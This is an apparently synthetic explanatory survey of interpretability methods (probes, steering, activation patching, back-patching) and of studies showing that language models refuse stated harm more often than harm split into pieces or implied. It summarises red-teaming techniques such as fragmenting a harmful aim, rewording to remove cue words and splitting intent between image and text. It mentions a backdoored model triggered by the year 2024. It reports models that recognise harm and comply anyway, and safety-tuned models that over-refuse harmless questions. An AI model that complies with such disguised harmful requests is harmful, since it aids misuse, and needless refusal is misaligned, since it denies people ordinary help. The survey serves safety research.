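# Where inferred harmful intent is represented in a language model's forward pass, and whether refusal reads it

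## The forward pass and the tools for reading it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to refuse certain requests, especially those that would help someone do serious harm. The models usually refuse when a request states its harmful aim outright, but refuse less often when they have to infer the aim from hints or from details scattered over a longer text. Several faults inside the network could produce that gap. The network may fail to infer the aim, or infer it without representing it as harmful. It may also represent the harm too late, or in a place that the refusal decision does not draw on. Or the harm may be represented in time and in the right place without affecting the decision. The outward behaviour is the same in each case, so telling them apart requires examining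 the numbers inside the network while it runs, which is part of a field called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the field's methods, and most of the definitions below follow it.

### One sentence on its way through the network

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method using the phrase "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". The phrase can also illustrate how the whole network works.

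A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example here treats each word as one token, so "The" is at position 1 and "in" is at position 4. The network looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start of the network, the stream encodes little more than which token is at each position. The examples here use two numbers per position, although real models use thousands.

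The network is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and one run of the text through the stack is a forward pass. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head computes a query q, a key k and a value v at every position by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The match between the query at position t and the key at position s sets a weight:

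weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d)

Here d is the length of the key, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to the stream at position t. An MLP block works on each position separately. It takes the vector h at that position and computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing and combining information, and MLP blocks as transforming it and often retrieving stored facts.

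Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this to the stream:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part adds its output to the existing state, so the final state at a position is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added.

In a simplified account of the Colosseum example, MLP blocks at position 2 add facts about the building to the stream there. An attention head at position 4 gives most of its weight to position 2 and copies the building's location to position 4. Suppose the state at position 4 enters the last layer as (1, 1), attention adds (0, 2) and the MLP block adds (0, 4), giving (1, 7). A fixed matrix W_U, the unembedding, then converts this state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has only three tokens, with the rows (0, 1) for "Rome", (1, 0) for "Paris" and (½, ½) for "the", the logits are 7,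 1 and 4, and softmax gives "Rome" a probability of 95 per cent. The model outputs "Rome", which becomes the token at position 5, and runs again to get the next token.

### Why a late result stays late

Within one forward pass, information moves only upward through layers and forward through positions. The state at "Colosseum" contains no information from the words "is in", because they come later. So if a text reveals an aim in fragments, no position before the last necessary fragment can represent the whole aim.

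The limit on depth is stricter. If a 40-layer network works something out at layer 30, position 4, layers 31 to 40 can use the result at that position and every later one. Layer 10 cannot use it at position 4, where it has already run, or at later positions, where its input comes from layer 9 and does not contain the result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can pass from later to earlier layers only through written tokens. Once the model has put the result into words, all 40 layers can process them, though each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. So if harm becomes recognisable at layer 30 and the components that trigger refusal read from layer 15, the recognition comes too late for them to use unless the model writes something that conveys it.

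He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how much can depend on that passage. They trained small transformers, the type of network described here, to multiply long strings of elements from a mathematical group with sixty members, which has to be done step by step. Four-layer models that wrote out the running product solved every length tried, from 8 elements to 128. When the written steps were erased, accuracy fell to chance, one in sixty. Models without written steps succeeded only up to a certain length, which grew with the number of layers. Putting two hints together takes far fewer steps, and the paper's theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so these results don't rule out a model inferring an aim in a single pass. They also don't establish how deep in the stack the inference finishes.

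Looped transformers are a partial exception to the one-way rule. They run the same block of layers several times before emitting a token, so a late result does pass through the earlier weights again. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model has such a design, which worried some safety researchers because more of the reasoning could then happen out of sight. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the same month, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The one-way rule still holds if each loop is counted as extra layers. Experimenters imitate the loop's effect in ordinary models with back-patching, which copies a late state into an earlier layer.

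### Reading the state

Researchers who want to find a property in these vectors often begin by subtracting averages. Let group A be texts about Italian landmarks and group B texts about French ones, and record the state at the last position of each. Say the A texts give (0, 5) and (2, 7), with mean (1, 6), and the B texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). The difference of means is

r = mean(A) − mean(B) = (1, 6) − (4, 2) = (−3, 4)

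This r is a direction, a line in the space of states along which a property varies. Here the property is the country. Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (−0.6, 0.8). The projection r̂ · h measures how far along the line a state h lies. The Colosseum state (1, 7) has a projection of −0.6 + 5.6 = 5.0, close to the Italian average of 4.2 and far from the French average of −0.8. The same subtraction gives the refusal direction when the landmarks are replaced with requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers.

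"Feature" is a related but stronger term. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of states that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Many features behave like directions, though researchers have found some that are curved surfaces or spread over several subspaces. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that single neurons make poor units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They trained a substitute network to break the MLP computations into cleaner features and followed these through small tasks. In one task, a model had to complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Features for the last three words fed features for writing their first letters, which fed a feature for writing "DAG".

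A probe is a small classifier that experimenters train on recorded states with known labels. The simplest is linear:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets w and b. If training gave w = r̂ and b = −1.7, the Colosseum state would get p = 0.96 and the average French state 0.08. But w need not match the difference of means, because training adjusts w and b to separate the labels as well as possible.

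The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the unembedding to a state from partway up the stack, logits = W_U h, and so shows what the model would output if the computation stopped there. At the state (1, 1), before the last layer, all three tokens score 1 and nothing favours Rome. The method assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final one, which often fails. Suppose a middle layer stores its two numbers in swapped order and holds (6, 1). The logit lens then reports "Paris". The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first multiplies the state by a matrix J, the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final state at the same and later positions:

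lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h)), where norm is the usual rescaling

In the toy case, J would swap the numbers back to (1, 6), and the lens would output "Rome". On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In later layers, they often included concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Changing the state

All these methods only read. To learn what a state causes, experimenters have to alter it and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

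h_new = h + α r

With α = 1, the average French state (4, 2) becomes (1, 6), and the top token changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

Ablation takes something away. To remove a direction, one subtracts the component of the state that lies along it:

h_new = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

For the Colosseum this is (1, 7) − 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (4, 3). The score for "Rome" was six points above the score for "Paris" and is now one point below it. Experimenters can also ablate a part of the network. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros. Removing the last MLP block's (0, 4) from the original (1, 7) leaves (1, 3), so "Rome" is only two points above "Paris". Mean ablation replaces the part's output with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

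Activation patching is more selective, because it swaps in a value from another run. The experimenter runs the model on a source text, "The Louvre is in", and saves the internal values. The model then runs on the destination text, "The Colosseum is in", while the experimenter overwrites one chosen value with its saved counterpart and lets everything downstream recompute. Say the Louvre run also enters the last layer at (1, 1), with attention adding (2, 0) and the MLP block adding (4, 0). Patching that MLP output into the Colosseum run gives (1, 1) + (0, 2) + (4, 0) = (5, 3), and the model now answers "Paris". A common score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use in their own variant of the method:

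effect = (patched − destination) / (source − destination)

The effect, measured by the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", is (−2 − 6) / (−6 − 6), or two thirds. Sun and colleagues warn that a part with a large effect may only collect or amplify what earlier parts produced.

The parts of the model that a patch can find depend on how the two texts differ. The Louvre and Colosseum texts differ in landmark, so patching between them finds parts that handle landmarks. If the source were an Italian translation, the patch would find parts that track the language. A patch can also swap only the component along one direction, which tests whether that direction carries the difference. For example, removing the component along r̂ from the Colosseum state leaves (4, 3). The Louvre state (7, 1) has a projection of −3.4 onto r̂, and adding that component gives (6.04, 0.28), for which the model predicts "Paris"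 by a wide margin.

The direction of copying also matters. Restoring a good value in a failing run tests whether that value is sufficient for the behaviour, and spoiling a value in a working run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests give different results when a behaviour needs two inputs at once, because restoring either input alone does not produce the behaviour, while spoiling either one breaks it. An aim that follows only from two fragments together probably depends on both in this way, so an experimenter who restored single parts and saw no change could wrongly conclude that they play no role.

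### What "intent" covers

People use the word "intent" for things that make quite different demands on a network. Sometimes a user states the aim outright, as in "I want to bake a birthday cake for my sister; what do I need?" A harmful aim expressed this openly is stated harm, and recognising it takes little more than reading the words.

A message can also imply the same aim without naming it. For example, one line mentions that the writer's sister turns thirty on Saturday, a later line asks how long a sponge takes in the oven, and another asks where to buy thirty small candles. No line mentions a birthday cake, but together they leave little doubt that the writer is making one. The network has to infer the aim by combining these lines. Because each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, the complete aim can appear only at or after the last part needed to infer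 it.

A purpose can also be guessed from context. Suppose a person who has mentioned a suitcase asks when the last train leaves for the airport. They may be catching a flight, meeting a friend or starting a night shift. The request is complete and innocent as it stands, and combining its parts can't settle the purpose, so a network could at best represent a probability. Inferred harmful intent includes both aims composed from parts and purposes guessed from context, but a failure to refuse means different things in the two cases. If the parts determine the aim, an answer suggests that information was lost during the forward pass. If the purpose is only a guess, the network could have estimated the probability well and answered because most people who ask have ordinary reasons.

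### Represented and used

A probe that finds an inferred aim in the residual stream shows that the network represents the aim, but not that refusal uses it. In the landmark example, the Italian texts score 4.0 and 4.4 along r̂ and the French texts score −1.0 and −0.6, so a probe tells them apart without error. Now suppose a later block reads the state only along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to r̂. It receives 3.0 and 5.8 from the Italian texts and the same two values from the French texts, so the country doesn't affect what the block does, even though the state represents it. If refusal depended on such a block, and a harmful aim varied along r̂, a probe would detect the aim without error but the model would still comply.

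A monitor only needs information to be present in the model's activations, so it hardly matters whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to misbehave whenever its input gave the year as 2024. A direction computed from a few yes-or-no answers about doing something dangerous, with no examples of the misbehaviour, picked out the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent (the chance that a triggered input scores higher than an untriggered one). This result shows that the direction is good for monitoring, but not that the misbehaviour depends on it.

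Steering, ablation and patching can test whether refusal uses inferred intent. If removing the activations' component along a direction makes refusals disappear, that component, or something removed along with it, was contributing to them. If refusals continue, they may not depend on the information in that component, or the same information may also be represented elsewhere in the network.

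## Models refuse stated harm more often than harm they must infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of stated and inferred harm. It tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims from AdvBench, a widely used collection of openly harmful requests, and presented each aim in four ways.

As a harmless example of the four conditions, suppose a library's booking assistant must decline any booking for a Monday, when the reading room is closed. In the explicit condition, the text asks for the room on Monday. In the two-piece condition, one sentence puts the booking on the day after the concert, and another puts the concert on Sunday. In the three-piece condition, each sentence depends on the one before. With four pieces, the model must also work out a bridge entity, an intermediate answer that the text never states, such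 as which festival the sentences describe, before it can identify the day.

The final instruction was the same neutral sentence every time. The material appeared either on its own or scattered through unrelated books, in texts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Another language model then graded every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the harmful aim), and the researchers calculated

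Safety Ratio = answers graded 1 to 4 / all answers

The averages over the 15 models were as follows, with the three assembled conditions combined.

| Length of text | Aim stated | Aim assembled from pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces only | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Most of the gap appears without any filler, and two pieces are enough to produce it. Without filler, the averages for two, three and four pieces were 60, 54 and 52 per cent. The gap was 44 points without filler and 53 points at the longer lengths. When Fu and colleagues resampled the 100 requests, the 95 per cent intervals extended only about four points either side, so the gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of requests. The pattern held for three models on all 520 AdvBench requests and for two models on 100 requests from another collection, HarmBench.

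The averages hide large differences between models. Over all the assembled conditions and lengths, GPT-5.2 had a Safety Ratio of 78 per cent, GPT-oss-20b 68, GPT-4.1 20 and Gemini 3 Flash about 13. GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 89 per cent when it saw only the pieces, but 48 per cent when filler brought the input to 64,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 scored only 24 per cent on the pieces alone, so filler had little room to lower its score. The two models may therefore fail for different reasons.

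Many of the 15 models write out reasoning before they answer, so a result computed late in the forward pass can re-enter the network as text. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini do not have this reasoning stage, and both refused stated harm more often than harm they had to infer. They are the closest test of what a model can do by the time it writes its first word, although they too can keep combining information as they write.

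### What the Safety Ratio counts

The Safety Ratio counts some answers as safe that aren't outright refusals. A grade of 2 means the answer offers a warning or generalities, a grade of 3 means it engages with the request without proper caution, and a grade of 4 means it contains prohibited material but doesn't directly do what the user wanted. All three grades count as safe, so the share of outright refusals can be no higher than the Safety Ratio and may be much lower.

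The measure also scores a model as safe when it loses one of the pieces and writes something useless. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scored 29 per cent with two pieces and 48 per cent with four, and the increase may only mean that it failed more often to put four pieces together. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this confusion by counting explicit refusals that cite harm separately from statements that the model cannot do the task.

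Two features of the material may bias the result in opposite directions. A separate model checked the 300 sets of pieces and found no piece that stated the whole aim, but 54 per cent of the sets had at least one piece that hinted at harm. Models may be refusing those sets because of the hint, which would make them look better at judging inferred aims than they are. However, the pieces supply much of the substance of an answer, whereas the explicit request supplies none. Models may be readier to reorganise material they are given than to produce it from memory, which would widen the gap in refusal rates for reasons unrelated to inference.

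### Whether the models can assemble the aim

Models seem to answer harmful requests that have been split into pieces even when they can combine the pieces. Fu and colleagues tested this by making a harmless counterpart for each harmful aim, splitting it in the same way and checking whether the model's answer recovered the whole. At 64,000 tokens with four pieces, GPT-oss-20b recovered 100 per cent of the harmless aims, but its Safety Ratio on the harmful ones was 40 per cent. The larger GPT-oss-120b recovered 95 per cent in the same condition and had a Safety Ratio of 37 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash recovered at least 95 per cent of the harmless aims in every condition, but its Safety Ratio dropped to 2 per cent with two or three pieces in the longest texts.

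So these models can assemble aims of this kind. The position of the pieces in a long text also made little difference to GPT-oss-120b, which counts against the idea that it overlooks material in the middle. But the distance between the pieces did matter. In texts of up to 16,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b had a Safety Ratio of 86 per cent when all the pieces were side by side and 68 per cent when they were spread throughout. For GPT-oss-20b, the figures were 74 and 72 per cent. Having to combine distant pieces seems to make the larger model less safe, even though it can combine them when the content is harmless.

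But the control doesn't show when the model combines the pieces. A model can write a complete procedure by working through the pieces in order, and it may represent the whole procedure internally only near the end of the answer, long after it has started to comply. It may also never represent the purpose at all. The library assistant can confirm a booking "for the day after the concert" without working out that that day is a Monday.

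### More reasoning, fewer missed harms

The GPT-oss models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and raising it made them safer. For GPT-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens, the average Safety Ratio over the assembled conditions rose from 12 per cent at low effort to 40 at medium and 63 at high. With the pieces alone, it rose from 72 per cent to 91 and then 92 at the same three settings.

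Fu and colleagues also classified the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b on 900 assembled requests at 16,000 tokens. Before some unsafe answers, the model combined the pieces in its reasoning but never identified the result as harmful. Before others, it noted a risk but still complied, adding a warning to its answer.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
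|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Between low and high effort the safe rate rose by 69 points, and the fall in unidentified harm accounts for about 60 of them.

Failure to identify the harm accounted for 78 per cent of the unsafe answers at low effort and 57 per cent at high effort. Yet the paper's abstract says that models often infer the harmful objective and then comply, which sounds as if they recognise the harm and help anyway. The two statements are compatible only if "infer the harmful objective" means working out an aim that happens to be harmful, without recognising it as harmful. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the harmless control doesn't directly establish how a model processes each harmful aim, and that the traces are observational.

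Their categories come from Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who got nearly the opposite result in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They ran reasoning models on 2,000 items from WildJailbreak, a set of requests that test safeguards. In nearly 80 per cent of the unsafe cases they analysed (93.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1), the model first identified the harm and then reversed that judgement in its reasoning. In over half of these reversals, the model answered but added a warning. In most of the rest, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent.

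The two studies used different models, requests and graders, so they can't establish that models mostly override harm stated in a request and mostly overlook harm they must infer. They do show that reasoning models don't have a fixed ratio of these two failures.

Models often comply with requests that they can identify as harmful when asked directly. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), reasoning models classified openly harmful requests as unsafe with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, but attacks on the same set of requests succeeded 60 to 95 per cent of the time. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that this gap depends on the subject. Open-weight models that had correctly identified a harm still gave guidance in 4 per cent of trafficking cases and 79 per cent of surveillance cases.

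A reminder can have a similar effect to a direct question. Fu and colleagues added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which told models to consider whether the combined information could do harm. The Safety Ratio on assembled aims rose from 68 to 97 per cent for GPT-oss-20b, from 20 to 76 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 78 to 99 per cent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also refused more harmless but sensitive questions, 13.3 per cent instead of 2.3. A progress report on the project at SoS-VO, a site for security researchers, describes the failures as "an activation gap rather than a complete absence of safety capability". That fits the prompt experiment, since the models could evidently judge most of these aims when told to. But the reminder may have either made the network compute a harm judgement that was previously missing or made refusal use one that was already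 there.

Safety training carried over less well to assembled aims. Two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with additional safety training reached a Safety Ratio of 100 per cent on stated aims, but 82 and 55 per cent on assembled aims, where the original model scored 34 per cent. Both versions also refused more than a third of the harmless questions in a test of overcaution, compared with 1.6 per cent for the original model.

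### Harmful aims and harmful words

Models may refuse stated harm partly because of how it is worded. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on words and phrases with overtly negative connotations. When they tested ten models on AdvBench requests rewritten to keep the aim but remove those words, the average share of unsafe answers rose from about 4 per cent to 88. The rewriting changed more than vocabulary, so the missing words can't explain the whole rise. Fu and colleagues' near-perfect scores for stated harm also come from AdvBench, so some of those refusals may depend on the wording. If so, moving from stated to assembled harm removes a cue as well as adding an inference.

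Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, came closer to separating the two. They gave robots ordinary kitchen tasks with a harmful reason attached and varied only how openly the instruction expressed the reason. The robot models can't refuse, so they tested whether guards, separate language models that screen instructions, would flag the instructions. Three guards flagged 92 to 98 per cent of the instructions that stated the harm bluntly and 0 to 6 per cent of those that implied it. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82 per cent of the implied cases, so it is hard to argue that the instructions were just ambiguous.

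An intermediate version of the instructions stated the harm as a plain fact. People identified 96 per cent of these, but two of the guards flagged 2 per cent or fewer and the third flagged 33 per cent. These instructions required hardly any inference but did not announce the harm bluntly, so for these guards much of the difference between stated and implied harm looks like a difference in phrasing. The study covers 51 reasons and five tasks, and its results may not apply to chat models, since the guards are trained to classify text rather than decide how to answer.

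### When only the picture and the words together are harmful

Researchers can also split a harmful aim between an image and a question about it. In an example from *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if it shows spoiled food. *MSTS* (2025), an early test set of this kind, has 400 prompts whose unsafe meaning is clear only when the image and text are combined. Two models also received text-only equivalents of the prompts and gave unsafe responses to these less often.

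In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference. In their pilot test, 98.3 per cent of responses were safe when the text expressed the harm and 53.3 per cent when the image did. They also read 200 failures by one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. In 37 per cent, the answer gave no sign that the model had noticed the risky element. In the other 63 per cent, the answer dealt with that element but raised no safety concern.

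A model may perceive a hazard that its answer ignores, so *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) asked three models separately about the hazard and about safety, using 60 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The models answered the perception question correctly for 48 to 51 pairs but gave the correct safety verdict for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where they judged an unsafe image safe, they had perceived the hazard. The models still usually assigned a higher probability to "safe" for a safe image than for an unsafe one, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Their verdicts therefore reflected some information about safety, but often not enough to classify both images of a pair correctly.

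The results in *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) suggest the opposite. Harmful requests succeeded 47 per cent of the time when the text expressed the harm and 32 per cent when the image was its main source. However, the benchmark compares harm in text with harm in images, and some of its images consist of written words, so a model may not have to infer the harm in an image.

These tests may also require less combining of image and text than they appear to. The study with the spoiled food examined five public sets of image-and-text prompts and found that every one allowed a shortcut through the image alone or the text alone. On pairs of prompts that shared an image, a classifier without access to the image separated safe from unsafe with an AUROC of 0.96. A model can therefore do well on such a set without combining the image and text, and a poor score may have little to do with its ability to combine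 them.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models have come out since Fu and colleagues' comparison, whose most recent systems included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and an open-weight Qwen model. They found that socially harmful content such as stereotypes got past the models' safeguards far more often when the harm was implied than when a prompt asked for it directly. They used a multi-turn method designed to defeat safeguards, so their results are a poor measure of how the same models would perform under Fu and colleagues' conditions.

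Two findings from Anthropic's own tests are less informative on this point because they don't separate stated from inferred harm. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept high rates of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved both models' behaviour, as they did for the older models. Models evidently still refuse stated harm more often than inferred harm, but there is no good estimate of the size of this gap in current models when the aim and the wording are held constant.

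### Five places where a refusal can fail

An unsafe answer shows that the model had assembled the relevant content by the time it finished writing, but not whether it represented the user's aim before the first word, whether it represented that aim as harmful, or whether anything that triggers refusal had access to that information. Written reasoning helps only a little, because a trace that never mentions harm could come from a network with no harm signal or from one whose signal didn't affect what it wrote. Changing the prompt doesn't settle these questions either, because a new instruction alters the whole computation.

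That leaves five possible failures, and which ones occur may vary between models or between requests to the same model. In the library example, "closed" stands for harmful and declining the booking stands for refusal. In the text, the concert is on Sunday and the booking is for the day after.

In a composition failure, the network never combines the parts of a request into the aim. It represents a concert on Sunday and a booking for the following day, but not a booking for Monday, so later layers cannot use the fact that the booking is for Monday.

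In a labelling failure, the network infers that the booking is for Monday but does not mark Monday as a day when the room is closed. It might correctly answer "Which day is this for?" even though its internal state represents closure no differently than it would for a Tuesday booking.

In a timing failure, the network represents the fact that the booking falls on a closed day, but the components that produce a polite refusal don't receive that information. It may form in a later layer than the one those components read. Or it may form early enough but at the word "after", while those components read only the last token of the message.

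A routing failure occurs when the mark is present early enough, at a position that the decision reads, but the decision doesn't use it. For example, the components that produce a refusal might respond only to the written word "Monday". *SafeDepth* (2026) similarly separates the "readout" of harmful intent from the "action" of turning it into a refusal.

Override happens later, while the model is writing. The network has recognised that the room is closed that day and a signal to decline has formed, but other considerations outweigh the signal. For example, the assistant might note that the room is closed on Mondays, suppose that the person asking is probably a member of staff, and then confirm the booking.

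## How a model combines facts inside one forward pass

How likely composition failures are to cause missed harm depends on how well a model can combine information before it writes anything. Researchers have mostly studied this ability with trivia questions that take two steps, or hops. One such question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The first hop goes from Dallas to Texas, which is called the bridge entity, and the second goes from Texas to Austin. A model that answers "Austin" straight away may have gone through Texas internally, which is called latent composition. Or it may have learned to link Dallas directly to Austin because the two often appear together in its training data. Trivia is easier to study than harmful requests because each hop has a known right answer that researchers can check separately.

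### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They replaced the model's MLP blocks with a substitute network of 30 million features, grouped the features active on this sentence by meaning, and mapped which groups activated which. The map contains a chain of three steps:

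1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name some capital.
3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together activate features for saying "Austin".

A shortcut to "Austin" that doesn't depend on Texas operates alongside this chain.

The map describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the name-a-capital features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the name-a-capital features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. So Claude computed the state and the kind of answer along separate paths and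 combined them later.

Next, they swapped the bridge entity from Texas to California. To find the California features, they ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas sentence, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap shows that later layers used the bridge entity to find the answer. It works like the earlier patch from the Louvre sentence to the Colosseum sentence, except that the swapped concept appears nowhere in the text. An inferred aim is also a concept that the text doesn't state. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, mainly when the new concept was not a US state, perhaps because it fitted less naturally into the rest of the computation.

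The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the network moves information about Texas to the position where it is used. The Dallas case shows that a commercial model can combine two facts in one forward pass, but not how often models do so.

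### Evidence for each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had already looked for the two hops on a larger scale. They used three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured how strongly each layer's state h pointed to the bridge entity's name:

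recall = log of the probability of "Stevie" under softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Researchers tested whether the network works out who "the singer of 'Superstition'" is by changing the song to "Thriller", which has a different singer. If it does, its recall of Stevie Wonder should be higher with "Superstition". This happened in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

For the second hop, they altered the state to increase this recall and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to the ones it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in about 60 per cent of cases. Both tests succeeded together in about 40 per cent of cases, where chance would give 25 per cent. Given success rates of 70 per cent for the first test and 60 per cent for the second, unrelated hops would succeed together in 42 per cent of cases, which is about the rate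 observed on average.

The averages combine very different question types, and in up to 23 per cent of those types both tests succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. If inferred intent follows the same pattern, a larger model could be better at recognising an aim without being better at using that information.

### Where the hops happen

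Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked at which layer each entity first becomes readable. They tested six open-weight models from the LLaMA and Pythia families on two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing, since those might not need both hops.

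The experimenters read the states with Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to describe its own activations. They write a second prompt that lists names, such as Syria, each followed by a short description, and ends with a placeholder. They then replace the state at the placeholder with one saved from the original question and let the model continue. If it writes about John Lennon, the saved state encoded him. Unlike the logit lens, this often works on early layers.

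In correctly answered questions, the bridge entity usually became readable in the early layers, at the last token of "the performer of Imagine". The answer became readable in later layers, at the last token of the whole question. Between these two stages, attention moved information from the earlier token to the later one. Biran and colleagues found signs of this transfer in 71 to 97 per cent of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

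This order suggests why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. The MLP blocks in different layers hold different knowledge. Suppose a network can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 5 to 15. If it identifies Lennon at layer 8, it can still look up Yoko Ono, but if it doesn't identify him until layer 18, the layers that hold the second fact have already run.

### Back-patching

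Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching, which gives the early layers a second chance. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. Run the question through the network and save the state at one position after layer 18, where the network has identified Lennon.
2. Run the same question again as far as layer 4.
3. Overwrite the state at that position with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and read the answer.

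Layers 5 to 15 now receive a state that encodes Lennon, so they can look up his spouse. The patch adds no information from outside the question, and the experimenter doesn't need to know what the bridge entity is.

The researchers applied back-patching to questions that a model had answered wrongly, although it answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. They tried many pairs of layers at two positions, the last token of the bridge phrase and the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, and the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrected at each position.

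| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Answer, correct answers | Repaired at bridge phrase | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
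| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching repaired between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, but a fixed patch chosen in advance would repair fewer. A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer network has 496 possible pairs. The experimenter also has to know the right answer to recognise which pair worked.

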